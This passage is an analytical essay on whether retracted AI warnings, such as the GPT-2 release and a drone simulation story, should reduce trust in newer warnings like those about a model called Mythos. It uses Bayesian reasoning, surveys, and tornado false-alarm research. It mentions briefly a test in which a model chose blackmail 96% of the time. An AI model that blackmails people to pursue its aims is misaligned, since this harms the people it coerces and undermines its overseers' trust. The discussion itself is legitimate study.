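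The mismatch is greatest for warnings about extinction. Neither the GPT-2 story nor the drone story involved a prediction that humanity would die out, so their failure is very weak evidence about that. Extinction warnings also have no track record to examine, because none of those discussed here has reached a date by which it had to come true. With no cases, Laplace's rule would return 1/2, which nobody should accept as the chance that AI will kill everyone. The rule's uniform prior is only a convenient way to represent ignorance, and for an event that extreme, people have to argue about how it would happen.

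### Warnings that give odds

Counting hits and misses treats every warning as a yes-or-no prediction, but many warnings claim only that something *might* happen. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient insists on trying an untested drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and the patient takes each dose and is fine. When the doctor warns against a higher dose, the patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had never claimed that the smaller doses were deadly, only that nobody knew they were safe.

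Alexander gives numbers for a similar case. Suppose that under one theory, each new weapon the West gives Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, that under another the chance is zero, and that both theories seem equally likely at first. After three weapons and no strike, the probability of the first theory has fallen only from 50% to 48.5%. Someone who had put the chance of a strike at 90% each time would have lost nearly all credibility. The loss of trust after a failed warning should depend on how confident the forecaster was, and OpenAI was not very confident about GPT-2.

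Critics of a proposed Californian AI safety law made a common complaint about AI rules, that people had already worried about smaller models that turned out to be harmless. But asking for models to be tested at a certain size is different from predicting disaster at that size, just as an airline that inspects an engine is not predicting a crash.

The comparison with a drug assumes that a fatal dose exists. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, and for hacking that is hard to dispute after July 2026. The dispute over extinction is about whether such a dose exists. The argument could also excuse someone whose warnings are always wrong, because there is always a larger dose. Alexander sees this problem and says people should stop trusting someone who keeps giving high odds of things that don't happen. Warners could make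 that easier by saying in advance what would change their minds, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in August 2019.

### The argument from coffee

Earlier in 2024, Alexander had written a more exasperated essay about people who dismiss AI risk by citing some other fear that came to nothing. His main example was a popular thread arguing that AI would be harmless because rulers had once feared coffee, which turned out to be harmless. Alexander could not see how anyone found this convincing. A single groundless fear proves only that groundless fears exist, which everybody already knew, and people have also worried too little about things that later killed many of them, such as tobacco and leaded petrol.

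Alexander tried to work out what the argument from past false alarms might be. It might be a reminder that panics are usually wrong, but then someone would have to show that needless panics outnumber neglected dangers. Or it might be one small piece of evidence among many, in which case its value depends on how the speaker found the example. One drawn at random from all past fears would be slight evidence, but one the speaker went looking for is almost worthless. Alexander noticed his own side arguing this way too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of a way to produce one. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that they are wrong about AI.

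The best reply to Alexander came from one of his readers, who suggested that people are applying a rule about speakers. Most of us learn that when a stranger frightens us and then offers to sell us the remedy, the threat usually isn't real. The coffee story is a quick reminder of that rule, so refuting the story doesn't disprove the rule.

This is probably right about the psychology, and it makes Palihapitiya's GPT-2 comparison look better than the coffee one, because GPT-2 is a much closer precedent. But people can't use the rule to tell whether a particular stranger is lying. Following it means getting a second opinion before they pay, and for Mythos they could get one within weeks.

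Collins and Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, compare doomsday predictions that came true with ones that didn't and look for features that separate them, which is a much better method than citing one example. They conclude that fears about AI may be misplaced. But someone who already knows how each prediction turned out can nearly always find a feature that sorts them. One feature they look for in a legitimate concern is a practical solution. Having one makes a warning more useful, but a danger can be real even if nobody knows how to prevent it.

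A rule that dismisses every alarm can also be right almost every time and still be worthless. *Rock is Strong*, which responds to another of Alexander's essays, describes a guard in a dull building who occasionally hears a noise that is always the wind. Suppose he hears one every night and burglars come once in fifteen years. If he never gets up to look, he will be right about 5,474 noises out of 5,475, but the owner could fire him, save his wages and be no less protected. Ignoring alarms makes sense when checking them costs more than the burglary would. Whether it makes sense for AI depends on how much effort checking takes and how large the loss would be, and a list of old false alarms doesn't show either.

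### Selection on both sides

Scientists who want to counter hype can overcorrect. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) described how language-processing researchers had begun to understate how well their best systems worked. Bowman called this underclaiming, and much of it came from citing old failures as if they were current.

In 2017, for example, two researchers showed that a program could automatically alter a reading test in ways that fooled other programs but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on one altered version. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same altered version, but papers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current" systems. Bowman also checked ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed such models, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. Someone reading these papers would have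 been comparing the successes of the newest systems with the failures of older ones.

People who cite GPT-2 against Mythos make a similar mistake. GPT-2 did little harm partly because it was weak, and seven years of progress separate the two models. As Bowman points out in his paper, developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and try to fix failures. An ability that a model has shown once will therefore probably persist, while something a model couldn't do in 2019 may be routine by 2026.

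Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it. The rule applies equally to alarming stories, and its last part is awkward for Anthropic. He explains that if a model makes any mistakes, a tester can build a test from only those mistakes, and the model's score of zero won't measure its general ability. The 96% in the blackmail test has the same limitation because it came from a much-redrafted prompt. Sacks's complaint to Fox Business that the study was "irresponsible" was sound on this point.

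Bowman was mainly worried about credibility. If critics play down a harmful system's abilities in the hope that companies will stop using it, a company that can see the system working will conclude that they don't know what they are talking about, and will then ignore them when they say, correctly, that it treats people unfairly. A hype critic who calls Mythos pure marketing runs the same risk with any engineer who has used it to find a real flaw. Bowman also thought society would prepare badly for powerful systems if researchers kept denying the progress leading to them. He considered hype just as real a problem, and probably worst in companies' publicity and in the media.

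Safety advocates make Palihapitiya's selection error in the opposite direction when they list only the incidents that investigators have confirmed, for example by citing the Hugging Face break-in and the British tests of Mythos but not GPT-2 or the drone. By Laplace's rule, two successes and no failures give an expected chance of 3/4 that the next story will be confirmed. Adding the two failures lowers it to 1/2, the same estimate the rule gives before any cases are counted.

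A fair list of warnings would need a rule for what to include, written before anyone looked at the outcomes. It would record who gave each warning, how likely they said the harm was, and when they expected it. It would keep unremarkable warnings, such as OpenAI's forecast that fake text would get cheaper to produce. It would also include harms that nobody warned about, because otherwise a source that never gave warnings would appear to have made no mistakes.

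## How far corrections have changed opinion of the field

Old alarms may have changed people's minds even if they are poor evidence about new ones. AI researchers argued over GPT-2 at the time, and one survey sampled them before the argument ended. Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about AI since 2021, but seldom about particular warnings. Officials are the hardest to study because the reasons they give for a decision may not be the ones that persuaded them.

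### Researchers

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of it. At that point OpenAI had released the half-size GPT-2 and was still withholding the full model.

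The survey took place seven months after critics had accused OpenAI of a media stunt. Researchers rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). OpenAI averaged 1.50, halfway between "not too much" and "a fair amount". This was the highest score of the ten companies listed, ahead of Microsoft at 1.43, DeepMind at 1.37 and Google at 1.35, but only 113 people rated OpenAI, so its lead over those three could easily be due to chance. Facebook scored 0.58, and non-governmental scientific organisations scored 2.12.

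They also had some sympathy for the idea behind the staged release. 59% agreed that institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of potentially harmful work before publishing it. Only 22% thought researchers must always share the trained model, while 84% thought they must always share a general description of their methods. OpenAI's decision to publish a paper but hold back the trained model fits those answers. But the review described in the question could be as short as an hour, so agreeing to it doesn't imply support for withholding a model for nine months.

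None of this isolates the effect of GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues ran the survey once, so we have no score from before February 2019 to compare with 1.50. OpenAI had also stopped being a pure non-profit in March of that year, which may have lowered trust in it for reasons unrelated to GPT-2. The paper discusses GPT-2, but the survey had no question about it. It did have one about Project Maven, and 59% supported Google's decision to drop that military contract. We would have learned far more from a similar question about GPT-2 than we do from the general ones.

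Many of GPT-2's angriest critics worked on language processing, which has its own conferences, so the survey's choice of conferences may also have left out a good number of them.

Interest in safety doesn't seem to have suffered. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a 2016 survey that defined safety differently. In October 2023, four months after the drone correction, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and about 70% wanted safety to have a higher priority. The samples differ too much for 68% and 70% to show a trend, but both figures count against any claim that the false alarms had turned most researchers against safety work.

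### The public

The best series on public opinion comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked American adults nearly the same question six times. The question is whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
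| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change happened between December 2022 and August 2023. In those months millions of people tried ChatGPT, the heads of the AI companies signed the statement on extinction, and Colonel Hamilton told and withdrew his story about the drone. Two months after he withdrew it, concern was 14 points higher than it had been in December. That rules out a lasting fall, but concern could have dipped briefly in June, since it might have been higher still in late May, when Pew had no survey running.

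The differences between the figures since then are small enough to be sampling error. The 2026 survey began eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and Chamath Palihapitiya compared the warning about it with the one about GPT-2. Concern was two points higher than the year before.

Gallup (2026) reports larger swings. In its surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The nine-point fall could reflect false alarms wearing down concern, but it could also reflect people getting used to chatbots. By 2026 the figure had almost recovered, although the drone story was still false. Pew's figures hardly moved over the same period, which suggests that feeling uneasy about AI is separate from judging its overall effect.

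Public opinion of AI was already worsening before the argument over Mythos began. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported on 30 March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. The figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), whose trend tables also show that the share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share saying the government does too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%.

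By the autumn, worry was very high. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a survey by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Single polls like these can't show what changed opinion. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos series in which 39% saw AI as bad for society in September, up from 36% in August and the highest since the series began in March. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise in a month could be chance, but the series shows no sign of a fall.

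### Do people think the companies exaggerate?

None of these polls measured whether people think AI companies overstate the danger of their products, which is the question that matters most to the hype critics. The closest evidence is a Politico poll that found most Americans accept AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity (described in Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

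People don't seem to accept the warnings out of trust in the companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people tend not to expect the companies to manage AI responsibly on their own. Most respondents feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more feared what people would do with the models. Hype critics treat distrust of the industry as a reason to doubt its warnings, but much of the public may take a warning from a company they distrust as an admission that AI is dangerous.

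The warnings may even be causing some of the concern, as Gavin Baker complained. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* had made the same argument in May 2026. It noted that Sam Altman had called Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos "fear-based marketing", and that his own company, OpenAI, restricted access to a new security tool soon afterwards. If Baker and the magazine are right, people were still responding to the industry's warnings seven years after GPT-2, rather than ignoring them as the villagers do in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

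### What a rising trend can show

A rise in concern shows that corrections have not made the public as a whole stop worrying, but not that they had no effect, because nobody knows how high concern would have been without them. Other worries were growing at the same time. In Pew Research Center surveys, for instance, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

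National polls are also too imprecise to detect the effect of a correction that few people heard. Suppose one adult in ten heard that the drone story was false, and a fifth of them stopped being concerned about AI as a result. That would be a strong effect on those people, but it would lower the national share who are concerned by only two points. Pew's latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the difference between two such surveys would have a margin of about 2.5. Pew would probably miss the change even if nothing else had affected opinion between the surveys.

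### Policymakers

A walked-back story is a reason for an official's decision only if the official knew the story beforehand and would have decided differently without it. If the official had already taken a position, the story is an argument added afterwards. These cases can sound identical in a speech, so it helps to compare when the official took the position with when the story came out.

David Sacks is the clearest case of an official using one of these stories. He accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, six months before he attacked the blackmail study on television. The study had been public since June 2025 and could have influenced him earlier, but on this evidence he seems to have used it to support a view he already held.

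Michael Horowitz's remark that the drone story should increase confidence in the Pentagon also came afterwards. He was defending his department over an embarrassing story rather than explaining a change of policy.

Donald Trump's stated reason for opposing a slowdown is his worry that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. That argument doesn't depend on any warning being false, so someone could believe everything Anthropic said about Mythos and still oppose a slowdown.

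The government's handling of Mythos suggests that the GPT-2 comparison had limited influence in Washington. Officials who thought Anthropic habitually raised false alarms would have had little reason to warn the banks or put export controls on the model.

In these episodes, no official justified a law, order or vote by citing GPT-2 or the drone. Private influence is still possible, because White House officials reportedly listen to Palihapitiya and a private conversation leaves no public record. Showing that his comparison changed a decision would require a memo, draft or witness from before the decision.

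Washington's inaction on AI is also not evidence that voters stopped believing the warnings. The Straits Times noted that politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had called for federal action and that little had followed. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control.

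### What false tornado alarms do

Researchers have studied the cry-wolf effect most closely in weather forecasting. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. The proportion varies from place to place, so researchers can ask whether people in areas with more false alarms take warnings less seriously.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to hold other factors constant. They estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas).

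These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe what people did when the siren sounded. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a large regional survey to study people's trust in warnings. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared the answers with the service's records and found that people's opinions of its accuracy depended partly on the errors they had lived through and partly on their knowledge and background. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did, though it's hard to see how else to measure trust.

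Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a real event what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. The coefficient was −0.020 for each percentage point in the false-alarm ratio, so a ten-point rise would correspond to about 18% lower odds of taking action. The paper urges caution about this result, which a larger study soon contradicted.

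Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four surveys with more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?*. A county's real false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, but those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. One possible explanation for the first result is that the ratio varied too little between counties to show an effect. It averaged about 88%, and for roughly 30% of respondents every recent warning in their county had been false.

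An experiment avoids some of these problems, because the researchers control how many false alarms each person gets. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. A computer program advised the students when to salt, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salting.

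Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) compares two groups that received salting advice from a program. The program recommended salting 45 times to the first group and was wrong 29 times (64%). It recommended salting 56 times to the second group and was wrong 38 times (68%). The second group followed the advice less, trusted it less (an average of 2.33 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.63) and made worse decisions.

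Some of that distrust was sensible. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile only when the chance of a freeze was above 20%. The program that raised more false alarms recommended salting whenever the chance reached 10%, so it often gave bad advice, and students were right to ignore it when the chance was below 20%. Cutting false alarms slightly below 64% made no significant difference. LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that false alarms might be "a subtle contributing factor" when people disregard warnings.

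Telling the students the probability of a freeze helped more than reducing the number of false alarms. A student who has read that the chance is 25% has no reason to feel misled if the night is mild. The same should be true of people who read AI warnings that give odds.

### Why tornadoes are an imperfect guide

On balance, the weather studies suggest that false alarms do some damage, though their findings differ on how much. It isn't obvious that this result carries over to AI. The National Weather Service issues thousands of tornado warnings, each for a particular area and a short period, and then checks whether a tornado touched down. AI warnings are rare and seldom include a date by which they could be judged wrong. They come from companies, academics, officers and campaigners, who often disagree with one another.

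This could weaken the cry-wolf effect, because people have few false alarms to learn from. Even with tornadoes, they don't keep careful count. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, nearly two-thirds answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. If people lose track of false alarms where they live, few can be keeping count of AI announcements.

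Retellings of these stories could also be more powerful because listeners usually can't check them. Someone who hears that GPT-2 was a false alarm usually has to take a podcaster's word for it, whereas they could look out of the window after hearing a siren.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true and 35% described a warning that nobody had good cause to give. Some in the second group said forecasters had lied. The quarrel over GPT-2 is similarly divided between defenders who saw a reasonable precaution and critics who saw a stunt. Believing that a warning was unjustified should damage trust far more than believing it was a reasonable mistake, which is one reason accusations about motive matter so much in these arguments.

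### The climate controversies of 2009 and 2010

Climate science is a closer comparison in one respect, because its critics also used a few episodes against a whole field. In November 2009 somebody published emails taken from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data. Two months later the UN's climate panel admitted that one of its reports had given a baseless date for when the Himalayan glaciers would disappear.

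Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2008 and again around the New Year of 2010, after the emails but before the admission about the glaciers. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), they concluded that the emails had reduced trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualist views. They also considered other causes, including the recession, unusual weather and a decline in news coverage. Official inquiries later cleared the scientists of fabricating data, so an accusation that did not hold up had apparently helped lower trust in them.

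Concern about AI has shown no comparable fall, but the climate case suggests that an average can hide a loss of trust among people who already dislike regulation. Opinion of AI is beginning to divide by party. About three-quarters of Democrats told the Associated Press that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. If GPT-2 or the drone story has changed minds, it may have done so mostly in one party.

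### An experiment that would test it

No study that either side cites has directly tested how a correction affects opinion of AI. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by randomly assigning several thousand adults to four groups and giving each group something different to read.

| Group | What its members read first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A corrected news story that has nothing to do with AI |
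| 2 | The drone story and its correction |
| 3 | The GPT-2 episode as Palihapitiya tells it |
| 4 | The same episode, with OpenAI's original doubts and what later models could do |

Everyone would then read two similarly serious new warnings, one from Anthropic and one from an unconnected government laboratory. They would estimate how likely each warning was to be sound, and say whether they would support a precaution with a stated cost. The researchers would ask again a month later, because the effect of a single article may fade quickly.

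The first group also reads a correction, so a general loss of faith in the news would not be mistaken for doubt about AI. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether the GPT-2 story lowers belief in Anthropic alone or in the government laboratory as well. The story would discredit the field only if it lowered belief in both. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show how much of the effect comes from what critics leave out. The second group would show whether a colonel's mistake lowers belief in people who had nothing to do with it.

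The groups would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share who believe a warning, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560 people

or roughly 6,250 altogether. That is about five times the size of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which is affordable for a university or a large polling firm.

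The experiment would measure the effect on people who read the story, so the researchers would also need a national survey of how many people have heard it. If Palihapitiya's version lowered belief by five points and one adult in ten had heard it, it would have lowered belief nationally by about half a point.
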